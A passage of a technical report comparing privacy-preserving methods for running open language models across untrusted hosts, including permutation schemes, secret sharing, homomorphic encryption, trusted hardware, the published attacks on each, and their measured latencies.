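The company returns the result, and the user adds s. The user then sees the real numbers but doesn't know their order, and can compute GELU or softmax exactly, as in an ordinary program. The two repeat the procedure with the reverse shuffle to get shares of the result in the right order. The whole process takes three rounds of communication for any function, whereas Zheng and colleagues count about 200 for PUMA's GELU.

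The next table gives their measurements for one layer of a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token. PUMA's times are too short for 1,500 rounds in a row, so many of its rounds probably overlap.

| | PUMA | PermLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | about 1,500 | 20 |
| Data sent | 33 MB | 0.49 MB |
| Time on a local connection | 8.8 s | 0.04 s |
| Time at 1 Gbit/s and 10 ms | 11.5 s | 0.12 s |
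| Time at 100 Mbit/s and 20 ms | 14.4 s | 0.24 s |

ChatGLM-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, took around 3 seconds per token on a simulated network with a 10-millisecond round trip, and around 7 seconds with a 20-millisecond round trip and less bandwidth. Zheng and colleagues compare the faster network to a link between Tokyo and Osaka. The output was identical to the unprotected model's. With a 70-millisecond round trip, the 20 rounds for each of the model's 28 layers would take about 20 seconds per token.

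### Why the number of possible orders doesn't matter

Zheng and colleagues argue that nobody could guess the right order, because the attention scores of 32 heads can be in more than 2¹¹⁷ orders and the 4,096 numbers of an activation in more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰. They also conclude that it would take exponential computing power to ignore the order, try every possible prompt and check which one produces the same set of numbers.

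That isn't true when the weights are public, because the attacker can test one token at a time, just as it can with ordinary activations, instead of guessing the whole prompt at once. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker only has to sort the numbers before comparing them. Suppose a host sees the shuffled activation (3, −1, 2), which sorts to (−1, 2, 3). A candidate token with the activation (2, 3, −1) gives the same sorted list, but one with (2, 3, 1) doesn't. The host can therefore identify the token without finding out how the numbers were shuffled.

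PermLLM also shuffles the positions of the tokens, but this doesn't help much either. In a decoder-only model, only one activation depends on the first token alone. The attacker compares each candidate for the first token with all the activations it has, and a match reveals the token and which activation belongs to it. The attacker then removes that activation and searches for the second token in the same way.

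Graphics cards round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the attack accepts any candidate whose activation is close enough. It uses a language model to choose which tokens to try first, which reduced the search to about 100 candidates per position. Recovering a 50-token prompt from unshuffled activations took around two minutes.

Thomas and colleagues tested six layers of two open models with 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered every token in 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts for Gemma-2-2B, and in 97.6% to 98.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Their conference paper *Hidden No More* (2025), which combines the attack with a new defence, reports that the attack also works against defences that add noise.

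These results don't directly break PermLLM as Zheng and colleagues designed it, because the party that sees the shuffled numbers is the user, who already knows the prompt. The shuffle protects the company's weights. If the weights are public, the user can see the numbers in their normal order, so shuffling is pointless. Shuffling would only be useful in collaborative inference if a second host took over the user's role, so that the client didn't have to take part in every layer. But that host could use the attack to read the prompt.

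PermLLM's secret shares are also weaker than CrypTen's. To run faster on graphics cards, PermLLM uses decimal numbers hidden by random noise about 100 times as large. A single masked number reveals very little, but a host that knows the weights could compare a candidate token with hundreds of thousands of masked numbers from all the layers, and much of the noise might average out. Zheng and colleagues point out that PermLLM can use whole-number shares instead, which don't have this weakness.

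### STIP and Centaur: shuffling the weights too

STIP shuffles the model's weights in advance so that a single server can run the whole model on shuffled activations. If π is the shuffle of the activation x, and π₁ is another shuffle, the developer replaces a weight matrix W with πᵀWπ₁. The server then computes

(xπ)(πᵀWπ₁) = xWπ₁

This is the correct result in a new order, which the next matrix expects. The server exchanges no messages within a layer and runs its usual software. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial chatbot with 70 billion parameters processed over 100 million tokens this way in three months. Each token took about 105 milliseconds, 12% more than without protection.

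However, STIP assumes that the server doesn't know the original weights, and in collaborative inference every host has them. Each row of the shuffled matrix contains the same numbers as one row of the original. A host could therefore sort the numbers in each row of both matrices, match the rows, work out π and use it to put the activations back in order. This means STIP gives no protection for an openly published model. Even a privately fine-tuned model may be at risk if its weights are close to those of the open model it came from.

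Thomas and colleagues argue that keeping the weights secret isn't enough either, because the server can run the shuffled model on its own guesses. It lacks only the embedding table. In many models, that table is the same as the output matrix, which the server already has in shuffled form. In other models, the server can collect embeddings from many requests.

Yuan and colleagues base their privacy guarantee on distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. By this measure, a shuffled activation is on average no more strongly related to the input than a single random combination of the input's numbers. But as Thomas and colleagues point out, a single number can be enough to identify the input. If the number is precise, the host can use it to tell which of 128,000 candidate tokens produced it.

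Centaur, a related system from 2024, fixes one leak in STIP. In STIP, the server multiplies shuffled queries by shuffled keys, which cancels the shuffles and shows the server the real attention scores. In Centaur, the developer and the server compute these scores on secret shares. But the developer still sees shuffled activations at the non-linear steps, so the sorting attack works there too.

### Cascade: each host gets some of the tokens

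The attack needs activations at positions close together, so *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) divides the text itself among several hosts. It assumes public weights and honest-but-curious hosts, as this report does.

Most of a layer treats each token separately, so each main host can compute the normalisation, the multiplications by weights and the feed-forward part for its own tokens. Attention has to combine tokens held by different hosts, and a second set of hosts does this. Each of these attention hosts receives the queries of one group of tokens and the keys and values of another. It returns a partial result, the largest score and the sum of the exponentials.

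The main host combines the partial results, weighting each by its share of the total of these sums. For example, if one attention host has scores of 2 and 0 and another has a score of −2, their sums of exponentials are 8.39 and 0.14. The first partial result gets a weight of 0.984 and the second 0.016, and adding the weighted results gives exactly the same answer as ordinary attention.

Suppose a host has the activations for tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. To use the activation at position 7, it has to guess tokens 3 to 7 together, which means about 10²⁷ combinations with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Thomas and colleagues think that no attacker could realistically search for more than two tokens at once.

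This estimate may be too optimistic for predictable text. If a language model reduced the search to about 100 candidates per position, as in the paper's own attack, five missing tokens would take about 10¹⁰ attempts. That is fewer than a search of all token pairs would take, which the paper describes as feasible. Much wider gaps are safer. If eight hosts take turns receiving eight consecutive tokens, each host has gaps of 56 tokens, which is far too many even for this search.

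But each host can read its own tokens, because it receives their embeddings in the first layer. With eight hosts, each reads an eighth of the prompt. Eight consecutive tokens are often enough for a full name, a telephone number or a short password. Giving the hosts shorter runs of tokens would split up such details but make the missing text easier to guess.

Thomas and colleagues measured this by training Gemma-2-2B to reconstruct the whole text from one host's activations after the first layer. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words the reconstruction and the original share in the same order. A score of 1 means the two are identical.

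| Consecutive tokens per host | 4 hosts | 8 hosts | 12 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.191 |

They also tested whether another language model, ModernBERT-large, could guess the missing words from the visible tokens alone. It scored below 0.1 with at least eight hosts and runs of at least eight tokens.

These tests don't rule out a better attack. Activations in deeper layers contain more information about earlier tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activation at the last position identifies the entire prompt. Thomas and colleagues say they don't claim provable security.

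Cascade is much faster than the cryptographic systems. With eight groups of tokens, BERT-base took 0.74 seconds to process 128 tokens over a wide-area network, compared with 0.09 seconds without protection. BERT-large took 1.58 seconds, compared with 0.27. For BERT-base, Cascade's hosts exchanged 76 MB, while PUMA's exchanged 10.8 GB. Thomas and colleagues list 33.9 seconds for PUMA, which would make Cascade 46 times as fast. But PUMA's developers reported the same time on their own servers, so the comparison probably involves different machines.

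The test used 18 machines, but a real network would need more, because a machine that did the work of several hosts would see more of the text. With eight groups, that means eight main hosts and 64 attention hosts, each on its own machine. An attention host sees tokens from two groups, so Thomas and colleagues recommend dividing each group further for attention. Dividing each into four lowered the reconstruction score to 0.24, close to that of a main host, but would require up to 1,024 separate attention hosts.

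If two of Cascade's eight main hosts colluded, they could read a quarter of the prompt, whereas any two hosts in PUMA can recover everything.

### Fission: shuffled numbers divided among evaluators

*Fission* (Ugurbil, Mouris and colleagues, 2025) combines shuffling with splitting. It comes from Nillion, a company that builds networks for computing on private data. One group of hosts multiplies matrices on secret shares, shuffles the results and reveals parts of them to other hosts, called evaluators. Each evaluator computes the non-linear function directly on the values it receives and splits the answer into new shares.

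An evaluator therefore sees actual values from the activations, but only some of them and out of order. Fission was 3 to 8 times as fast as CrypTen on texts of 256 tokens, and the largest models tested had 1 billion to 1.3 billion parameters. According to Nillion's list of papers, Fission also reduces traffic by a factor of up to 8.

Thomas and colleagues didn't test their attack on Fission, but the same principle applies. An evaluator that knows the weights can compute a candidate token's activation and check whether it contains the numbers the evaluator received. During prefill, the numbers from hundreds of tokens may be mixed together, so many wrong candidates could match by chance. During decoding, all the numbers come from one new token, so a few thousand of them would probably be enough to identify it. If the evaluators colluded, they would have the complete shuffled activation, as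 in the attack on PermLLM.

Without a proof or a test against this attack, it is safer to assume that an evaluator can read at least the answer.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and blocks access by other software, even the operating system. The machine's owner can start a program in it but isn't supposed to be able to see the program's data. Before sending a prompt, the client asks the chip for an attestation, a statement of which software the chip is running, signed with a key that can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.

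Inside the TEE, the model runs on ordinary numbers, so it computes softmax, layer norm and GELU exactly. The hosts exchange no more messages than in Petals. The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design instead of trusting the hosts not to collude.

The overhead depends on how often data enters and leaves the TEE. Yuan and colleagues tested Llama 2 on ordinary A100 graphics cards with a TEE in the main processor. The table gives the times for a batch of ten 100-token inputs.

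| Use of the TEE | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 s | 8.64 s |
| First and last layers | 1.96 s | 9.45 s |
| Every layer | 3.38 s | 31.32 s |

Using the TEE in every layer made the larger model 3.6 times slower. Using it only in the first and last layers adds less than 10%, but that version is meant to protect the weights and leaves the other layers' activations on an ordinary graphics card.

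Running the whole model inside a TEE avoids most of these transfers and slows inference far less than any cryptographic method. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 in TEEs on Intel processors. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and latency rose by less than 20%. On Nvidia's H100 graphics card in its confidential mode, throughput fell by 4% to 8%.

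### Attacks by the machine's owner

Yuan and colleagues warn that TEEs can leak data through side channels, such as the time an operation takes or the order in which a program reads its memory. Software updates can fix some of these leaks, but they can't protect the data from an owner who opens the machine.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By comparing ciphertexts, the researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, a host can convince the client that the prompt is going into a TEE when it isn't. The researchers also showed that the attack undermines the confidential mode of Nvidia's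 cards. Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, uses a $50 device and works on an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. A cloud company can limit the risk with locked buildings and cameras, but a volunteer host has the machine at home and can spend as long as necessary attacking it.

Most volunteers couldn't run the model in a TEE anyway. Nvidia provides its confidential mode on data-centre cards such as the H100, but not on GeForce cards such as the RTX 4090. The computer also needs a server processor with a suitable TEE. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a commercial example of a private cloud, runs only on Apple's chips and operating system.

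### Talaria and masked multiplication

Talaria, presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, needs secure hardware for only part of the computation. Ordinary graphics cards multiply masked activations by the weights, and the secure hardware does the rest, including the non-linear steps. This suits collaborative inference because the weights take up most of the memory and multiplying by them accounts for most of the arithmetic.

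The simplest mask is a random vector r that the shielded machine adds to the activation x. It can remove the mask after the multiplication because

(x + r)W − rW = xW

If the numbers wrap around, as in secret sharing, x + r reveals nothing about x. But the shielded machine needs rW, which takes as much work to compute as xW. It can compute rW in advance or get it from a second graphics card whose owner doesn't collude with the first card's owner. The shielded machine's owner could still attack it physically.

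When the weights are public, the client can take the place of the shielded machine. It would send x + r to one host and r to the other, subtract the second host's result from the first's, and compute the non-linear steps itself. The encrypted design described for BumbleBee divides the work the same way, but with ciphertexts instead of secret shares, so this design would need just as many round trips. For LLaMA-7B with 64-bit numbers, the client would exchange about 34 MB per token with the two hosts, which takes about 3 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. The hosts would use ordinary integer arithmetic, so their multiplications would be far faster than multiplications on ciphertexts.

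*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for the same setting, with an open model, a client with little memory and two servers that don't collude. It is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than in ordinary inference. That would fit a design in which the servers only multiply by the weights and the client does the rest. The protocol allows for malicious servers, because the client can check the result with data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. To use Llama 2 70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model locally.

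## Latency and trust compared across the systems

A result such as "11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA" holds for one model, one network and one set of trust assumptions, and most research groups choose their own. To see how many published results are comparable, Das and colleagues checked every pair among 62 systems on eight points, including what the systems hide, who must not collude, what kind of model they run and whether the times include preparation. Only one of the 1,891 pairs matched on all eight.

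### Why published times can't be ranked

The first checks ruled out most pairs. Only 395 pairs ran comparable kinds of model, and 277 of those altered the model to a similar degree. Of those 277, 58 also made the same trust assumptions, kept the same information secret and counted overhead the same way. Many of the 58 still failed because a paper omitted a detail, such as whether it measured a batch. Even if every omission counted as a match, only 93 pairs would be comparable.

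Only the latencies of NEXUS and Euston, a 2026 system that also uses homomorphic encryption, can be compared, because one is a reimplementation of the other on the same benchmark, though the two papers differ in whether their totals include the user's own preparation. *Breaking Euston* reports that Euston's method of compressing the input before sending it reveals a pattern in the random masks, which the model's owner can use to recover the input.

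Of the 62 systems, 49 hide the weights as well as the input. Hiding the weights is unnecessary for an openly published model, so these systems' times are higher than collaborative inference on such a model would require, by an amount that varies between systems. Relative speeds also depend on the machine. BumbleBee's lead over BOLT, for example, almost disappeared in the *FuseFSS* runs.

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 CKKS systems for models of up to 8 billion parameters in *SoK* and found similar obstacles to comparison. One remedy is to rerun the systems under the same conditions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for representative systems in *SoK*, a separate review of private transformer inference. They also checked whether the original results were reproducible and used their findings to recommend protocols for different settings.

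### One test on the same hardware

Huang and colleagues used the same type of graphics card, an A6000, to compare an optimised version of CrypTen for ordinary secret sharing, SIGMA for function secret sharing and NEXUS for FHE. The table shows how long each system took to run BERT-base on a single 128-token text. "Total" includes the time spent preparing and delivering triples or keys.

| Round trip and bandwidth | Ordinary sharing, online | Ordinary sharing, total | Function secret sharing, online | Function secret sharing, total | FHE |
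|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms, 50 GB/s | 5.2 s | 5.3 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s | 149 s |
| 0.02 ms, 1 GB/s | 8.2 s | 9.1 s | 2.3 s | 24 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 182 s | 183 s | 33 s | 38 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 186 s | 187 s | 34 s | 55 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 232 s | 243 s | 47 s | 301 s | 149 s |

These latencies are partly estimates. Huang and colleagues ran both hosts on one machine and calculated the network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. One of BERT-base's matrix multiplications didn't fit in the card's memory under FHE, so they extrapolated its time from that of a smaller multiplication.

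Function secret sharing is the fastest of the three on every network if the hosts already have the keys. Otherwise, it is the slowest on the last network, because the hosts have to wait for about 17.5 GB of keys. The keys would take 23 minutes to arrive over a 100 Mbit/s home connection, which is less than a fifth as fast as the last network.

FHE inference is now much faster than the 602 seconds that THOR's developers reported for BERT-base on an A100. You et al. ran THOR's encrypted version of the model under CKKS in 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, so nearly all of the improvement over THOR came from better software. Their implementation took 26.9 seconds on an RTX 4090, 15.0 seconds on one H100 and 4.94 seconds on eight H100s.

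This changes the ranking for hosts that are far apart. FHE on one consumer card now takes less time than function secret sharing on any of the three 70-millisecond networks, even when the keys for function secret sharing have already been delivered. A faster card would hardly help function secret sharing on these networks, because even on the fastest of them it spends about 32 of its 33 seconds waiting for messages. Within one building, function secret sharing is still over ten times as fast as FHE on the RTX 4090, unless the hosts have to wait for keys.

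Huang and colleagues expect computing speed to keep improving faster than network delay, because the speed of light limits how far delay can fall. That would favour FHE further. However, when they left the search for the largest score out of the secret-sharing systems to match the FHE version, FHE's time grew fastest as texts became longer.

Data transfer accounts for most of the cost of running secret sharing, and graphics-card time for most of the cost of FHE. At the $0.02 per GB that Huang and colleagues assume for fast links, delivering 17.5 GB of keys costs 35 cents per text. Their 149 seconds of FHE would cost about 15 cents at their rate for a graphics card. Ordinary secret sharing used the least energy, although its processors were idle much of the time, waiting for messages.

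### What batches can and can't do

Hosts that process 128 texts at once can send the messages for all of them in the same rounds. On the 70-millisecond network with 50 GB/s, this let ordinary secret sharing process 51 times as many texts per second. Function secret sharing processed 25 times as many, or 6.4 times as many with preparation included.

Slower networks limit the benefit of batching. At 70 MB/s, ordinary secret sharing took about a minute per text in a batch, including preparation, compared with four minutes for a single text. But each user would have to wait more than two hours for the whole batch. Function secret sharing gained almost nothing from batching once preparation was included, because every text needs its own keys.

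Hosts would have to combine tokens from many users to fill batches while generating answers. This would let them serve more people, but no one would get an answer sooner.

### A latency budget for 80 layers

Two of the networks in the table have the same bandwidth and differ only in their round-trip time. Comparing them shows how often the hosts wait for each other:

ordinary sharing: (182 − 5.2) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 2,500 round trips

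function secret sharing: (33 − 1.3) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 450 round trips

Divided by BERT-base's 12 layers, these give the counts mentioned earlier, about 210 per layer for ordinary sharing and 38 for function secret sharing. Open models with about 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 70B, have 80 layers. If each layer needs as many round trips as in BERT-base, one pass takes at least

80 × 210 × 0.07 s ≈ 20 minutes with ordinary sharing

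80 × 38 × 0.07 s ≈ 3.5 minutes with function secret sharing

The next table gives the waiting time per pass for other distances. The last column is for designs where the client computes the non-linear steps, with four round trips per layer.

| Round-trip time | Ordinary sharing | Function secret sharing | Client computes non-linear steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ms | 20 min | 3.5 min | 22 s |
| 10 ms | 2.8 min | 30 s | 3.2 s |
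| 1 ms | 17 s | 3 s | 0.3 s |

These times leave out all computation and assume unlimited bandwidth. They also depend on three further assumptions:

- **Similar layers.** Llama uses RMSNorm and SiLU where BERT uses layer norm and GELU, which changes the count somewhat. Longer texts add a little, because each doubling of the length adds one level to the search for the largest score. That is eight rounds per layer in CrypTen and two in SIGMA.
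- **A full round trip for each round.** The earlier estimate of almost four minutes for a 32-layer model on CrypTen counted only half a round trip. Doing the same here would halve the waiting times in the two secret-sharing columns.
- **The right number of rounds.** With the 90 rounds per layer implied by the projections in *FuseFSS*, SIGMA's wait at 70 milliseconds would be over eight minutes instead of 3.5.

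None of these assumptions changes the conclusion for distant hosts. To match the 0.2 seconds per token of unprotected collaborative inference, function secret sharing would need a round-trip time below 0.07 milliseconds, even if everything else took no time. Light travels about 14 kilometres through glass fibre in that time, so the hosts would have to be within 7 kilometres of each other.

Speculative decoding could shorten the wait for a single user. A small model on the client's machine predicts the next few tokens, and the hosts check them all in one pass. Das and colleagues mention a private system that works this way. If each pass produced four tokens instead of one, the wait per token would fall by three quarters, to about five minutes with ordinary sharing at 70 milliseconds.

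### Maverick: few round trips and only one host

The last column of the table is no longer purely hypothetical. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for open models in which an untrusted server multiplies by the weights and the client does everything else. As in the masked multiplication described earlier, the client sends x + r instead of the activation x and later subtracts rW. The difficulty with the earlier scheme was that computing rW took as much work as computing xW.

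Maverick avoids this by building the mask from a public matrix G and a secret vector e that is almost entirely zeros:

r = eG, so rW = e(GW)

G and W are public, so anyone can compute GW once, in advance. To get rW, the client combines only the few rows of GW that correspond to the non-zero entries of e. The mask looks random to the server as long as nobody finds an efficient way to solve a problem called dual learning parity with noise. There is no second host to collude with, and in a chain, every host would see only masked numbers.

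For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with the 135 milliseconds it would have needed to do the multiplication itself. The 7.3 milliseconds include checking the host's result, so the client would also catch a cheating host. Softmax, normalisation and activation functions run as ordinary code on the client. The only approximation comes from rounding weights and activations to whole numbers, which changed the perplexity of two Qwen models by at most 0.04%.

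Merbaum and colleagues tested the private version on Qwen2.5-72B. The trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks in advance. It ran on a data-centre graphics card connected to the untrusted card by NVLink, a very fast link between cards. Merbaum and colleagues say that the private version needs a low-latency connection because every matrix multiplication takes a round trip. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers, so four round trips per layer at 70 milliseconds each would add about 22 seconds to each token.

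Storage could also be a problem for a home user. GW has more entries than W, so the client probably needs more disk space than the whole model takes up, although it reads only a small part of GW for each mask.

### Projections for a 70-billion-parameter model

Das and colleagues used published measurements to estimate the cost of running larger models. Gupta and colleagues had tested SIGMA on several model sizes, so Das and colleagues could fit a power law:

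cost ∝ Pᵝ

Here P is the number of parameters and β is the fitted exponent. When Das and colleagues left out the 13-billion-parameter model and predicted its time from the smaller models, the prediction was off by 7.7%. The other systems had only one measurement of a large model, so they scaled it up, assuming that computation grows in proportion to P.

| System | Run behind the projection | Time at 70 billion | Data sent | Time at 405 billion |
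|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 128 tokens, fast local network, keys already delivered | 115 s | 58 GB | 6.4 min |
| PUMA | Second generated token after an 8-token prompt, 20 Gbit/s | 27 min | 21 GB | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | 8-token prompt and one generated token | 2.3 h | 18 GB | 13 h |
| NEXUS, average in a batch of 32 | 8 tokens, four A100 cards | 7.6 min | not listed | 44 min |
| NEXUS, one user | The same, without dividing by 32 | 4 h | not listed | 23 h |

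An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token on a machine with data-centre graphics cards. Das and colleagues describe the private-inference figures as the time to generate one token, but the rows aren't equivalent.

SIGMA's row is for 128 tokens processed together. Sending its 58 GB of online traffic would take 77 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. If traffic is proportional to the number of tokens, a single new token needs only about 0.45 GB, which would take 36 seconds. Between distant hosts, the round trips would then take longer than sending the online traffic, at 3.5 minutes. The keys remain a larger obstacle. Das and colleagues estimate that the 128-token pass needs 1.4 TB of them, which would take 31 hours to download at 100 Mbit/s.

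**PUMA** probably ran without a KV cache. If we scale the earlier estimate for a version with a cache in the same way, that version would take 3 to 10 minutes per token instead of 27 on machines close together.

**BumbleBee's** projection starts from the slower 2023 version. Starting from the later one gives about 80 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

NEXUS's latency is no longer representative of FHE. Cachemir takes 97 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. If that time also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 14 minutes per token on A100 cards, with many hosts sharing the encoded weights. That is still much less than four hours, and it hardly depends on the distance between the hosts.

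These estimates extrapolate from measurements on models five to ten times smaller, and Das and colleagues point out that such an extrapolation can't account for a new limit at the larger size, such as running out of memory. The estimates are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as a ranking of the systems.

### Who has to be trusted, and who has to stay online

In BumbleBee and Maverick, the client takes part in every layer. In Cachemir and similar systems, it only has to choose each token.

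Kanpak and Unat (2026) removed even this step with AR-HE, described in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. AR-HE chooses each token under encryption, looks up its vector and feeds it back into the model, so the client can send one prompt and stay offline until the answer is ready. But with GPT-2 small on one H100, it took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. A 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours. Cachemir, where the client chooses the tokens, is over five times as fast per token on a model about 65 times as large.

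The next table compares what the client has to trust in each system and what slows each system down. It assumes that the weights are public and that the hosts follow the protocol. CrypTen, PUMA and SIGMA need a separate group of hosts for each part of the model.

| System | Who could read the prompt | Who must stay online | Softmax and normalisation | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | All hosts in one group together, or one host with the dealer of the triples | Every host in the group | Repeated squaring and Newton's method | Round trips |
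| PUMA | Any two of the three hosts in a group | All three hosts | The same, with cut-offs for extreme values | Computation nearby, round trips at a distance |
| SIGMA, FuseFSS | Any two of the two hosts and the dealer | Both hosts | Lookup tables | Key delivery, then round trips |
| BumbleBee | Nobody | Client and host, in every layer | Approximations on shares | Multiplication on ciphertexts |
| Themis, Cachemir | Nobody | One host at a time, and the client once per token | Polynomials | Computation, especially bootstrapping |
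| Maverick | Nobody | Client and host, in every layer | Exact, on the client | Round trips |
| PermLLM, with a second host in the user's role | The host that sees the shuffled numbers, on its own | Both hosts | Exact, on shuffled numbers | Round trips |
| Cascade | Each host reads its own tokens; colluding hosts read more | All main and attention hosts | Exact, on visible numbers | Number of machines |
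| Secure hardware | An owner who physically attacks the machine | One host at a time | Exact | Very little |

"Nobody" means even all the hosts together couldn't read the prompt without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption or the masks. It doesn't mean the answer is correct, and of the systems in the table, only Maverick has a built-in check for wrong results.

### What the hosts still see

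Even a perfect protocol hides only the messages' contents. Das and colleagues say a system can still leak the length of the text, the number of tokens, the batch size and the amount of traffic. They found that some papers include such leaks in their security model, while others exclude or don't mention them.

The hosts can tell the prompt's length from the size of the first message and the answer's length from the number of passes. These lengths usually reveal little about an ordinary question. They reveal more if a host already suspects that the user is submitting one of a few known documents, because the documents may all differ in length. The hosts also see when the user writes, the length of each pause, which model the user chose and, unless the client hides it, the client's network address.

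The client can hide the lengths by padding every prompt to, for example, 512 tokens and continuing to request tokens after the real answer has ended. With Cachemir, padding every answer to 200 tokens would require more than five hours of computation even for a one-word reply. The client could read the reply as soon as it arrived, but the hosts would have to keep computing.

Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption would largely remove some leaks found in ordinary services. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on chatbots that send each token to the user in a separate encrypted packet. The packet's size reveals the token's length, and from these lengths alone, the attackers reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. With these methods, the data for every token has the same size, however long the token is. The hosts also perform the same operations for every text of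 the same length, so the computing time reveals little beyond that length.

Speculative decoding would weaken this protection. The hosts would see how many guesses the client accepted after each pass, and therefore which parts of the answer were easy to predict. The client could avoid this by accepting the same number every time, but would lose some of the speedup.

Encryption also prevents leaks through shared caches. Many services store the attention keys and values of common prompt openings to respond faster when another user sends the same opening. An attacker can send a guess and tell from the response time whether another user recently sent the same text. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit that found caching at 8 of 17 commercial providers, 7 of which shared the cache between users. Hosts can't share hidden keys and values between users because each client's data has its own encryption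 key or random shares.

In all of these systems, only the client should be able to read the answer. But if the client's software passes the answer on, for instance as a query to a search engine, the recipient sees that text in full. A host that also runs the search engine could then match the query to the conversation by its timing.
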